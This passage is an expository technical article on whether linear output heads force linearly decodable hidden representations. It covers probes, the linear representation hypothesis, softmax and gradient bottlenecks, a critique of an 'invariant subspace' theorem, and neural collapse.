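# Whether neural networks need linearly decodable representations, and how the output head shapes them

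## Readouts, hidden states and the meaning of "linearly decodable"

An artificial neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by a matrix of adjustable weights and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. A network's hidden state at a given layer is the vector it holds there for a given input. The last step, called the readout or head, turns the final hidden state into an output. In most language models and image classifiers, the head is a single matrix.

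A linear classifier can often recover the sentiment of a sentence from a language model's hidden state, or the positions of the pieces from the hidden state of a network that plays a board game, even though these networks are nonlinear. One explanation is that if the output head is linear, the layer before it may have to encode information in a form that a linear map can decode. Testing this explanation requires a few distinctions that the literature often blurs.

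### Encoder and head

*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) writes a classifier as f(x) = Wφ(x). The encoder φ turns an input x into a hidden state of N numbers, and W is a matrix with one row for each of the C possible answers. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic kind of network, the encoder is everything up to the second-to-last layer. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the encoder is all the blocks plus a step that selects one vector, such as the one at the last position in the text. W is then the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token.

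Writing h for the hidden state and adding a bias b, the head computes

z = Wh + b.

Each entry of z is a logit, the score of one class. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities: p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Suppose h = (2, 1), the bias is zero and W has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The logits are 2, 1 and −3, and softmax gives probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the predicted class is the one with the highest logit. The bias isn't essential either, because appending a constant 1 to every hidden state makes b one more column of W.

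A two-layer head has the form

z = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂,

where σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, give the same formula for the MLP block inside a transformer. A two-layer head is therefore a familiar component in an unusual place.

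The final matrix W₂ of a multilayer head is still linear, so the boundary between encoder and head is partly a matter of convention. Someone could count σ(W₁h + b₁) as the last hidden state and describe the same network as having a linear head. A claim about "the layer beneath the head" would then concern a different vector. Chou and colleagues deliberately place the boundary at the final linear layer, because MLPs, convolutional networks and transformers all have one. Studying how a multilayer head affects the layer beneath it requires placing the boundary lower, at h.

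### Present, decodable and used

Suppose a hidden state h = (a, b) consists of two numbers, each either −1 or +1. It contains the information about whether a and b are equal, since their product is +1 when they are equal and −1 when they differ.

If a and b are each 1 or −1, whether they agree is not linearly decodable from the pair (a, b). A linear test would compute w₁a + w₂b + c and answer "agree" when the result is positive. The results for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) add up to 2c, as do the results for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first two results would have to be positive and the other two negative, so 2c would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. The best linear test gets three of the four cases right.

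Now suppose the encoder also computes the product, so that h = (a, b, ab). The property is then linearly decodable from the third coordinate alone. Whether the network uses that coordinate depends on the computation that follows. If the head is linear and all its weights on the third coordinate are zero, overwriting that coordinate with any value does not change the output.

A two-layer head can tell whether the numbers agree from the original pair alone, by computing ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b), which equals 2 when they agree and 0 when they differ. This network uses a property that no linear test can recover from the hidden state beneath its head. Linear decodability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to use a property.

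Showing that information is present in a hidden state is a weak result, because a fixed encoder cannot add information about its input. It can, however, change how hard that information is to extract. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) reports evidence of this from an audit of eight pretrained language models on geometric constraints. A linear classifier given only a problem's raw parameters scored 0.372 at identifying the relations in it, where chance is 0.125. Gradient-boosted trees, which are nonlinear, scored about 0.70 on the same parameters. Linear classifiers on the models' hidden states scored 0.678 to 0.720, about the same as the trees scored without a language model. Pretraining accounts for only part of this improvement over the linear classifier on raw parameters. Linear classifiers on copies of the models with random weights scored 0.174 to 0.220 lower than on the trained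 models, but still above 0.372.

A linearly decodable property must also be decodable on new inputs. When a hidden state has thousands of coordinates, a linear classifier (which researchers call a linear probe) can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred examples, so success on those examples is little evidence about the hidden state.

Information can be decodable from a trained network's hidden states even if the network makes little use of it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports an example in transformers that process sequences of nested brackets. Probes could decode from the hidden states the nesting depth, a distance between positions, and the top of the stack (the most recent bracket still open). Removing the parts of the hidden state that the probes had identified for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, whereas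 blocking attention to the top-of-stack bracket destroyed it. The two interventions are not fully comparable, because one erases a subspace and the other cuts a connection, but the near-zero effect for depth and distance does not depend on that comparison.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the opposite case in vision transformers that count objects. The researchers used patching, which copies hidden states from one run of the model into another. Patching the middle-layer states at the object positions flipped the predicted count, although probes recovered little about the count from those same states. In the final layer, probes read the count well from the states at the object positions, but patching those states had no effect on the prediction. Patching cannot show whether the middle-layer states carried the count in a form the probe missed or only passed on some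 intermediate signal.

### Decodable and linearly represented

Linear decodability concerns what an observer can get out of a hidden state. Linear representation concerns how the hidden state is put together, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give each a separate definition. They describe an input by the values z₁, …, z_m of m features, where a feature is any numerical property of the text. The features have a linear representation if

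h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m,

with one fixed vector a_i for each feature. They have what Garg and colleagues call linear accessibility if each feature also has a probe vector b_i whose dot product with h comes within a small error ε of z_i. The first condition restricts the hidden state and the second restricts the decoder.

A linear representation does not guarantee linear decoding. Suppose three features share a hidden state that is a single number, h = z₁ + 2z₂ + 3z₃, and at most one of them is on (equal to 1) at a time. The features add up as the definition requires, and h is always 0, 1, 2 or 3, so a lookup table recovers all three features. But feature 2 is on only when h = 2, and no single threshold separates 2 from both 1 and 3.

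Linear decodability also doesn't imply that a variable makes a fixed additive contribution to the hidden state. Let h = am, where a is −1 or +1 and m is 1 or 10. The sign of h always matches the sign of a, so a is linearly decodable. But switching a from −1 to +1 increases h by 2 when m = 1 and by 20 when m = 10.

When features add up, a probe for feature i measures Σ_j z_j (b_i · a_j). Every other active feature leaks into the measurement unless a_j is nearly orthogonal to b_i. The vectors a_i and a_j may themselves be far from orthogonal, so the direction b_i that best detects a feature can differ from the direction a_i in which the network writes it.

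Because of leakage, linear decoding requires more neurons. If at most k of the m features are active at once, nonlinear decoding can recover them all from a number of neurons proportional to k log(m/k). Garg and colleagues prove that linear decoding requires at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) neurons, and that on the order of k² log m is sufficient. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the figure for nonlinear decoding and nearly quadruples both figures for linear decoding. The lower bound also applies to yes-or-no features that a linear classifier detects with a threshold. These results describe the best possible arrangement, which training may not find.

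Researchers also differ on whether "linear" covers only features that lie along a single direction or also features that fill a small subspace of two or more dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes its multi-dimensional features as linear in the wider sense and nonlinear in the narrower one. The standard example is a circle, such as the one some language models form for the days of the week.

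### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions in the space of hidden states. The phrase spread after *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022). In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

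Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes two forms of the claim. The weak form holds that "some or many" of the features that networks use are directions, and the strong form holds that "all (or the vast majority of)" them are. Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, because finding many linear features is little evidence about the rest. Barez and colleagues express the strong form as h ≈ Σ α_i φ_i, where each φ_i is a fixed direction and α_i is its strength for a given input. On the evidence so far, they regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings but reject it as a universal law.

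Later authors tend to shorten Smith's wording to "some" and "all", which changes what evidence could refute the claim. One confirmed nonlinear feature refutes "all", but refuting "the vast majority" would require a census of features, which nobody has. No counterexample can refute "some", because a defender can always reply that the claim did not cover that feature. Lee and colleagues conclude that the weak form, which most papers rely on, hardly qualifies as a scientific hypothesis.

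### What a testable claim has to name

They propose testing specific claims instead of asking whether the hypothesis is true in general. Each claim would name the model M, the location l in the network (usually a layer), the feature f, and the distribution of inputs D on which to evaluate it. It would also specify which of two kinds of claim it is.

A claim about formation holds if, for some matrix W and bias b, Wh + b predicts the feature on inputs from D with an average loss of at most ε, a tolerance fixed in advance. If the loss counts mistakes, this means an accuracy of at least 1 − ε. A claim about use also requires that intervening to change the feature's representation at l changes the model's output in the corresponding way.

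A network trained on records of the board game Othello shows why the feature has to be on the list. As Lee and colleagues recount, linear probes for black versus white stones in its hidden states reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. With the same model and games, probes for "my stone" versus "your stone", where "my" refers to the player about to move, reached 99 per cent at the fourth layer. A stone's colour follows from whose stone it is and whose turn it is, so colour is a product of two simpler properties, like ab in the example of agreeing numbers. Someone who tested only for colour could have reported that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

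The layer also matters because the main theoretical arguments for linear structure assume that softmax acts directly on the product of the hidden state and the unembedding matrix, which is true only of the last hidden state. Experiments, however, most often find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

Their definition calls a feature "linearly represented" when an affine map recovers it. This is linear decodability, and it doesn't require contributions to add. The definition also covers use only for features that pass the formation test. It therefore excludes a two-layer head that computes agreement from (a, b), even though intervening on a or b would show that the network depends on whether the two agree. For networks with multilayer heads, use has to be tested even where linear decoding fails.

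### The test case and the questions

In modular arithmetic, the numbers run from 0 to p − 1 and then start again, as on a clock. With p = 113, the value Chou and colleagues use, 100 + 20 gives 7. Small networks can learn modular arithmetic from examples, and researchers can write down the resulting representation exactly. They can also replace the linear head with a multilayer one and see what happens to the representation beneath it.

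Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the architecture forces a feature to be linearly decodable if the network decodes it through a linear interface such as the unembedding matrix. If so, a network with a linear head cannot solve its task unless the features it decodes through that head are linearly decodable, and a multilayer head should remove this requirement.

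Saurez and colleagues contrast their account with earlier work by Jiang and colleagues, which attributes linear structure to the next-token objective and to the implicit bias of gradient descent, its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. On that view, many arrangements would work for the output head, and training leads to the linear one.

Or is linear decodability only common across features and networks, without being guaranteed by either the head or the training procedure?

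## What a linear output layer requires of the layer beneath it

A linear head gives the right answer when the right class gets the highest score. The head alone requires nothing more of the hidden state, so a few small geometric examples are enough to show how much linear structure this condition guarantees.

### The highest-score condition

Let w_k be the row of W for class k and b_k its bias. The head picks class t when

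(w_t − w_i) · h + (b_t − b_i) > 0 for every other class i.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, use this form of the condition to work out which classes a given head can predict. Each inequality confines h to one side of a flat boundary, and class t has the highest logit where all these half-spaces overlap. This region is convex, so if class t has the highest logit at two hidden states, it also does everywhere on the line between them.

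A network with a linear head is correct on every input exactly when its encoder puts each hidden state inside the region that the head assigns to the correct class. In that case, a flat boundary separates any two classes, but a property shared by several classes need not have its own direction, and the contributions of different properties need not add up.

Training usually minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the right class. A low cross-entropy requires this probability to be close to 1, which is a stronger condition than the right class having the highest score. When each input has one right answer, this adds no new condition on the geometry of the representations, because multiplying W and b by a large number keeps the same class highest and pushes its probability towards 1.

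A linear head can distinguish any number of classes using a hidden state that is a single number. Suppose that number is c and the head gives class j the logit 2jc − j². This equals c² − (c − j)², so the class with the highest logit is the whole number nearest to c. When c is 7, class 7 has a logit of 49, classes 6 and 8 have 48, and all other classes have less. The gap of 1 between the highest logit and the next highest stays the same however many classes there are. If all weights and biases are ten times larger, softmax gives the right class a probability above 0.9999.

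A network could therefore add modulo 113 with an encoder that outputs the answer as a plain number, without any circles or Fourier features. More generally, suppose the encoder sends each class k to a different point p_k, in any number of dimensions. The logit 2p_k · h − |p_k|² is largest for the class whose point is nearest to the encoder's output h, so every answer is correct.

When the answers lie in order along a line, a linear probe cannot separate 7 from all the other answers, because no single threshold separates it from both 6 and 8. A linear probe also cannot separate even answers from odd ones. The output head gets 7 right only because it compares 113 scores.

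The bias is essential here. Without it the logits are 2jc, so only the class with the largest j can win when c is positive, and only the class with the smallest j when c is negative. A head without a bias needs two dimensions, which are enough for any number of classes. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) shows this by placing the rows of W at different points on the unit circle and pointing the hidden state for class t along w_t, which gives class t the highest score.

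These arrangements need very large hidden states or biases. With 113 evenly spaced points on the circle, the largest logit exceeds its neighbours by only about 0.0015 times the length of the hidden state, so a gap of 10 requires a hidden state about 6,500 long. On the line, the biases go as low as −12,544. Training may well avoid such arrangements, but their existence refutes the claim that a linear head requires a richer one.

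### Four classes on a square

The line is an extreme case, but a square shows the same gap between classes and their properties with small weights. In the earlier hidden state (a, b), a and b are each 1 or −1, and each of the four combinations can be a class. If each class's row of W is its own corner of the square, the right class scores 2, its two neighbours score 0 and the opposite corner scores −2, so the head is always correct, even without a bias.

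The class determines whether a and b have the same sign, but no linear test of (a, b) can recover this. So a linear head can produce a perfect answer from a hidden state in which a simple property of that answer is not linearly decodable.

After softmax, adding two output probabilities is enough to tell whether the signs agree. The two classes with agreeing signs have a combined probability of 0.79 at the corner (1, 1) and, by symmetry, at (−1, −1), but 0.21 at the other two corners. No linear probe on the logits can make this distinction, because the logits are linear in h.

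If the encoder adds the product ab as a third coordinate, the corners become (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), which no longer lie in one plane. They are now affinely independent. In general, K points are affinely independent if they span K − 1 dimensions, as three points do when they are not on one line. A linear test in three dimensions has three adjustable weights and an adjustable constant, so it can produce any four outputs at four affinely independent points. All 16 ways of labelling the four classes "yes" or "no" are therefore linearly decodable. On the flat square, 14 of the 16 are, and the exceptions are "signs agree" and its opposite.

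The head is correct with either arrangement, so correctness can't decide between them. The guarantee for affinely independent points also assumes that the hidden states of each class lie at or near one point, which the highest-score condition doesn't require. The guarantee can't cover a language model's whole vocabulary, because tens of thousands of tokens would need almost as many dimensions, and hidden states have only a few thousand.

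### What a narrow hidden state rules out

A model needs very few hidden dimensions to pick one right answer. Language models have a harder task, because many words can follow the same text and the model has to match all their probabilities. The width d of the hidden state limits how well it can do this. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2018) called this limit the softmax bottleneck in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*.

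The true log probabilities of tokens form a table with one row per context and one column per token. The model's table of logits is the product of a matrix of hidden states with d columns and a matrix of token weights with d rows, so its rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most d. Taking the log of the softmax subtracts the same number from every logit in a row, which can raise the rank by 1. If the true table has a rank above d + 1, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context, as *Sigsoftmax* (Kanai, Fujiwara et al., 2018) explains. A more powerful encoder with the same d would not remove this error.

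The square is the smallest example of this limit. The logits of opposite corners always sum to zero, so the probabilities of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same product as those of the other two classes. Suppose the correct prediction in some context is one half each for (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The head cannot give both of them more than a quarter, because their product would then exceed 1/16, while the other two classes would share less than half the probability and have a product below 1/16. A bias could favour one diagonal, but it would favour the same one in every context.

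*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word Distribution* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem with words. If the output vectors of "king", "queen", "woman" and "man" form a parallelogram, with "king" and "woman" at opposite corners, a model cannot make those two words likely while ruling out "queen" and "man".

It is less clear how much this limit hurts performance in practice. Yang and colleagues avoided it by averaging several softmax distributions. They reported perplexities (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 47.69 and 40.68 on two standard text collections, which improved on the best results of the time. But such a mixture changes more about the model than its rank. Grivas and colleagues cite evidence in the other direction, a speech recogniser whose designers cut its parameters by 30 to 50 per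 cent with a lower-rank output layer and saw no increase in word errors. Even two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability in every context, because in Godey and Artzi's circle construction, lengthening the hidden state raises that probability continuously from an even share to nearly 1.

That construction chooses W freely, but a trained network has a fixed W, which may make some tokens unreachable. *Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) proved that, without a bias, a token can never score highest if its row lies inside the convex hull of the other rows, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The token's score is then the same weighted average of the other tokens' scores, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The line fails without a bias for the same reason, because every slope except the smallest and the largest lies between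 two others.

Demeter and colleagues used an approximate search to look for such words in small recurrent language models. In one family of models, the search flagged 6,155 words at width 50 and 2,064 at width 200. At width 50, the 500 flagged words with the highest peak probabilities had an average peak of 0.004 per cent, against 44.3 per cent for the top 500 unflagged words. The counts depend on the search's threshold, which the researchers set so that it would flag at least 1,000 words.

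In the line example, biases of −j² let every interior class win somewhere, so they were wrong to argue that a bias can never let an interior word win because it only changes the word's probability by a constant factor. The biases in the model they checked were small, though, so the effect there may have been real. Grivas and colleagues included the bias and used linear programming to decide exactly whether any hidden state satisfies all the inequalities for a token. Among 7 language models and 143 translation models, they found unreachable tokens in 13, all translation models, and those tokens were rare and noisy. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that a check with the same code found none in two more language models.

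A linear output layer restricts the full ranking of classes more than it restricts which class ranks first. Grivas and colleagues show that with four classes, two dimensions and no bias, a head in general position (with no special alignment among its rows) can produce only 12 of the 24 possible rankings. Training can change which 12 rankings the head can produce, but not the number of them.

### Does the head also slow down training?

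In 2026 a dispute began over a different drawback of the narrow hidden state. During training, the gradient at the logits is a vector g with one entry per token, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The hidden state receives Wᵀg, which has only d entries. Multiplying by Wᵀ removes any part of g that is perpendicular to all the columns of W.

Godey and Artzi argue that this compression harms learning. In five families of language models, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, they found that the lost part of the gradient had 95 to 99 per cent of the full gradient's length. Because the lost and surviving parts are perpendicular, their lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem, so the surviving part still has 31 to 14 per cent of the original length, rather than 5 to 1 per cent. That fits the cosine similarities they measured between the full gradient and the surviving part,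 which were mostly 0.1 to 0.3.

One experiment measured how the rank of the output head affects training, using eight models of about 2 billion parameters, each trained on 11 billion tokens. All had the same transformer with hidden states of width 4,096, but each head was built from two matrices that limited its rank to a value between 32 and 4,096. The full-rank model reached the rank-32 model's final loss after only 700 million tokens, about a sixteenth of the data. The last doubling of the rank, from 2,048 to 4,096, still added 0.55 points to the weighted average benchmark score.

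A lower-rank head also restricts the distributions that the model can express, so this experiment does not isolate the gradient's effect. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, separated the two effects in much smaller models. One version kept the ordinary head and updated its weights as usual, but reduced the rank of the gradient sent back to the hidden state. Another used a lower-rank head throughout, as Godey and Artzi had done. The table gives each version's increase in validation loss over normal training, averaged across five runs.

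| Model | Rank kept | Gradient only | Whole head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-level, width 32 | 16 | +0.063 | +0.144 |
| Byte-level, width 32 | 8 | +0.080 | +0.183 |
| Byte-level, width 32 | 4 | +0.202 | +0.293 |
| 8,192 tokens, width 96 | 48 | +0.059 | +0.180 |

Restricting the whole head was worse every time than restricting the gradient alone. Restricting the gradient alone still produced between a third and two thirds of the damage, with the largest share under the most severe cut. The smallest effect, the gradient-only penalty in the larger model, is also the least certain. Its 95 per cent interval includes zero without the run that Murugan had used to choose learning rates.

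Murugan also objects to the word "lost", because the part of the gradient that never reaches the hidden state still updates W. In the byte-level model, removing that part from the update raised the loss by 0.625, more than any cut in the table. Adding thousands of output classes that were never the correct answer barely changed the loss, although such classes are not a realistic substitute for a larger vocabulary.

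The two sides also interpret a toy task differently. In Godey and Artzi's SpamLang, each sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol. Transformers increasingly fail to learn this as the vocabulary grows, even though there are weights that would solve the task. Murugan replies that a sequence of 64 identical symbols is only one independent example. At the largest vocabulary in the original experiment, each symbol appeared in about five sequences. A simple model trained on a related task, with 128 training positions per symbol, reached 100 per cent accuracy when those positions came from 128 separate draws and 26.6 per cent when they came from two.

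Godey and Artzi extend their case in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), where they add a second head that predicts a token by pointing to an earlier position in the text. This gives the gradient another route. On SpamLang with 512,000 symbols, ordinary models reached 34 per cent accuracy, while models with the copy head solved the task. But a copy head can repeat a symbol without learning anything about it, so its success is also compatible with Murugan's explanation. On ordinary text, blocking the gradient from the copy head to the rest of the network removed most of the head's benefit. That is better evidence for the bottleneck, though the block also stops the network from learning to supply what the copy head uses.

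Both sides accept that the compression exists. It is still unclear whether the hidden states would improve if the missing directions got through, and Murugan's largest model is nearly a thousand times smaller than those in the original experiment. Even a harmful bottleneck would only limit how efficiently a network learns, and would not make the properties in the hidden state linearly decodable.

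### The Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem

The examples so far suggest that a linear head guarantees little about the properties of its classes. Saurez and colleagues reach a much stronger conclusion with what they call the Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem. Its premises about the network hold for standard transformers:

- Each layer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream.
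- The unembedding matrix reads this vector linearly, and so does the part of attention that carries content from one position to another.
- The same weights apply at every position and in every context.

The decisive premise concerns the feature. The theorem covers only features that Saurez and colleagues call communicable. At least two contexts must share a value of the feature, and there must be a fixed weighting φ of the logits such that

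φ · Wh(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c.

Here f(c) is the feature's value in context c, and g maps each value to a number. The definition must exclude a constant g, because otherwise φ = 0 would make every feature communicable. The theorem shows that the part of h(c) relevant to the feature lies in the same subspace for all contexts.

With u = Wᵀφ, the premise becomes u · h(c) = g(f(c)), so the feature can be decoded from every hidden state with one fixed vector. The line along u is already the kind of subspace described in the theorem's conclusion, because it doesn't depend on the context and the component of h(c) along it determines g(f(c)). The theorem therefore restates linear decodability in terms of a subspace rather than deriving it from the architecture.

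The published proof is looser than this. It splits h(c) into a feature-relevant part and a remainder perpendicular to u, and states that this split is unique, which is true only if the relevant part has to be parallel to u. Otherwise any vector perpendicular to u can move from one part to the other, and the "invariant subspace" could be the whole space.

The premise is in one respect stronger than linear decodability, because it requires u · h(c) to take exactly the same value in every context that shares the feature's value. In the earlier example, the hidden state is h = am, where a is a sign and m is 1 or 10. A linear head decodes a perfectly, but the reading for a = 1 changes with m, so a is not communicable. On the square, "signs agree" is not communicable either, because the readings at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) can be equal, and those at the other two corners can also be equal, only if u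 is zero. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to "signs agree", the property whose decodability was in doubt.

Showing that linear structure is necessary would require proving that the features a network relies on must be communicable. Saurez and colleagues offer an argument from capacity. About 50,000 tokens cannot each have their own perpendicular direction in 4,000 dimensions, so it is more efficient for them to share directions for features such as "mammal" or "European", which seldom matter in the same context. But this compares only two designs, and a head can tell tokens apart without perpendicular directions, as in the circle example. The argument may describe what is efficient in training, which would be a fact about optimisation. Jiang and colleagues also explain linear structure through optimisation.

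To limit the dimension of the subspace, Saurez and colleagues also claim in the appendix that if a feature has K linearly separable values, the centres of the hidden states for each value "must be affinely independent". If this were true, a linear head would require far more of the layer beneath it, and a language model with 4,000 dimensions could never output more than 4,001 different tokens. The square is a counterexample, since a linear head gets all four classes right although their centres lie in one plane. The line is another, with 113 classes in one dimension.

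The step holds if "linearly separable" means that a linear test can separate every possible group of centres from the rest. For four classes, this means that all 16 labellings are decodable, which a linear head doesn't require. K centres never span more than K − 1 dimensions, but K classes don't always need that many, so the properties of a decoded class aren't guaranteed to be linearly decodable too. This problem doesn't arise for K = 2, because two different points are always affinely independent.

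Saurez and colleagues also trained networks with a multilayer head, but what happens beneath such a head cannot show what a linear one requires.

### What the head leaves free

The condition that the network's answer must get the highest score applies only to the last hidden state. An earlier layer can represent a and b while a later block computes their product, so the answer need not be linearly decodable before the end. Whatever an early layer adds to the residual stream does remain in the sum that the head receives after a final normalisation, but later layers can cancel or override that contribution, since the head constrains only the total.

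Input embeddings, the vectors a network looks up for each token before its first layer, are even less constrained by the output head. In modular addition, they could be 113 arbitrary vectors, provided the encoder can distinguish them and compute the answer from them. Some language models use the same matrix for the input embeddings and the head. In those models, the head's requirements also apply to the embeddings, but they still concern only which token scores highest.

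A linear output layer doesn't constrain how the layer beneath it represents properties that don't affect the output. Modulo 113, both 100 + 20 and 3 + 4 give 7, as do 111 other ordered pairs. The encoder may send all 113 pairs to one point, which erases which numbers were added, or scatter them throughout the region where the head outputs 7. The head's answer is the same either way, but a linear probe for the first number would fail completely in the first case and might succeed in the second.

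## How training with a linear head arranges the features

A linear head can classify every input correctly whether the classes lie on a line, around a circle or at the corners of a square. Training determines the arrangement, and in image classifiers it tends to produce a particular one that makes far more properties linearly decodable than the head requires.

### Neural collapse

Engineers usually keep training a classifier after it gets every training example right. The error cannot fall any further, but the cross-entropy can, because wider gaps between the right logit and the others push the right class's probability closer to 1. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured the last hidden states during this phase. They trained 480 networks from three families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image collections.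 For each of the 21 combinations of family and collection, they analysed the network with the lowest final test error. As training went on, four things happened together:

- The hidden states of all training examples in a class shrank towards one point, the class mean.
- Measured from the average of all hidden states, the class means approached equal lengths and equal angles, as wide as equal angles can be.
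- Each class's row of W came to point along that class's mean.
- The head came to pick the class whose mean was nearest to the hidden state.

Papyan and colleagues call this pattern neural collapse. The arrangement of the means is a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex for short. In its standard form, the class means are the columns of

M = √(C/(C − 1)) (I − (1/C) 11ᵀ),

where C is the number of classes, I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones. This amounts to taking C perpendicular unit vectors, subtracting their average from each and rescaling the results to length 1. A network may also rotate or rescale the whole arrangement.

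The cosine between any two columns is −1/(C − 1). This is the widest equal angle possible, because the sum of C unit vectors at equal angles θ has squared length C + C(C − 1) cos θ, which cannot be negative. With two classes, the columns point in opposite directions. With three, they point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and with four, to the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

The tetrahedron is the arrangement (a, b, ab) from the earlier example of agreeing signs, whose corners have pairwise cosines of −1/3. If a four-class network collapses, "signs agree" therefore becomes linearly decodable, although the task never asks for it. The same is true of any numerical property of the classes. Suppose class c has the value v_c and the mean m_c. The probe u = Σ_c v_c m_c then gives

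u · m_k = (C/(C − 1)) (v_k − v̄),

where v̄ is the average value, so the reading is the property itself apart from a known scale and offset.

Collapse weakens the evidence that probes can provide. In a collapsed network with 113 answers, a linear probe can separate even answers from odd ones, but it can also separate any random half of the answers from the rest, so its success at parity isn't evidence that the network has learned anything about parity. Complete collapse would also erase information about which two numbers the network added. However, Papyan and colleagues measured the shrinking on training examples, so hidden states for new inputs may retain more.

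### Why cross-entropy and weight decay favour the simplex

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which is roughly equivalent to adding a penalty on squared weights to the loss. Theorists often study weight decay in the unconstrained features model, a simplified problem in which freely adjustable hidden states replace the encoder. The penalty there applies to the squared lengths of the hidden states and of the rows of W. If every class has the same number of examples, the simplex follows from a short argument.

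For a fixed W, cross-entropy is convex in the hidden state and the penalty is strictly convex, so each class has exactly one best hidden state h_c, which all its examples share.

Next, consider the gaps between the right logit and each wrong one. For a given average gap, the loss is lowest when all gaps are equal, because narrowing one gap raises the loss by more than widening another by the same amount lowers it. With w̄ as the average row of W, the average gap is

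(1/(C − 1)) Σ_c (w_c − w̄) · h_c.

For a given total squared length, this sum is largest when the rows average zero and each w_c is the same multiple of h_c. Equal gaps then mean that |h_c|² − h_c · h_k is the same for every ordered pair of classes. Swapping c and k shows that all the lengths are equal, so all the dot products are equal. Since the vectors sum to zero, the cosine between any two is −1/(C − 1), and the vectors form a simplex.

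On the earlier square, where every row and hidden state has squared length 2, the cross-entropy is 0.254. A tetrahedron with the same lengths lowers it to 0.189. The difference is much larger with 113 classes. On a circle, a gap of 10 required a hidden state about 6,500 long, while a simplex with rows of the same length requires one 9.9 long.

The argument is idealised, because in practice weight decay acts on the encoder's weights and not directly on its hidden states. Papyan and colleagues used weight decay in all their networks, so their experiments don't show whether cross-entropy alone would lead to the same arrangement. They also trimmed unbalanced datasets so that every class had the same number of examples.

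A simplex needs at least C − 1 dimensions, which is more than a language model has for its vocabulary. *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (2023) describes a later generalisation that replaces equal angles with an even spread over a sphere. Four classes spread evenly in two dimensions form a square, where "signs agree" is not linearly decodable. On this account, whether training makes the property linearly decodable depends on whether the hidden state has a third dimension.

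### When more layers follow

Collapse can also occur in hidden layers that are followed by more nonlinear layers. *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (2024) cites experiments by Rangamani and colleagues in which the hidden states of examples from the same class drew together in intermediate layers.

In *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, however, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) proved that the full simplex-like pattern is not the best solution in deep versions of the unconstrained features model, outside special cases such as two layers or two classes. The penalty on several successive layers favours solutions that use fewer dimensions.

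A network of linear layers shows why. To multiply a signal along one direction by a strength s with the smallest sum of squared weights, each of the L layers should multiply it by s^(1/L), which gives a sum of L · s^(2/L). With two layers, the sum is 32 for either one direction of strength 16 or four directions of strength 4. With four layers, it falls to 16 for the single strong direction but stays at 32 for the four weaker ones.

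Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, extended the result to cross-entropy. At the best solutions, the number of directions with non-negligible strength stays below a fixed bound, however deep the network is. They argue that collapse still appears often in practice because it is more common in the loss landscape than other configurations where training could settle.

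These results matter for a multilayer head because its input is a hidden state with several layers above it. If K class means span fewer than K − 1 dimensions, Radon's theorem guarantees that there is at least one group of classes that no linear test can separate from the rest. A low-rank solution beneath a multilayer head would therefore make some properties of the answer impossible to decode linearly, though the theory doesn't identify which ones.

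### Heads that never train

The head may not need to learn if the encoder can move its hidden states freely. In *Fix your classifier*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018) kept the head fixed throughout training, except for one overall scale, and found little or no loss of accuracy on most tasks. The encoder learned to produce hidden states that the fixed head would classify correctly.

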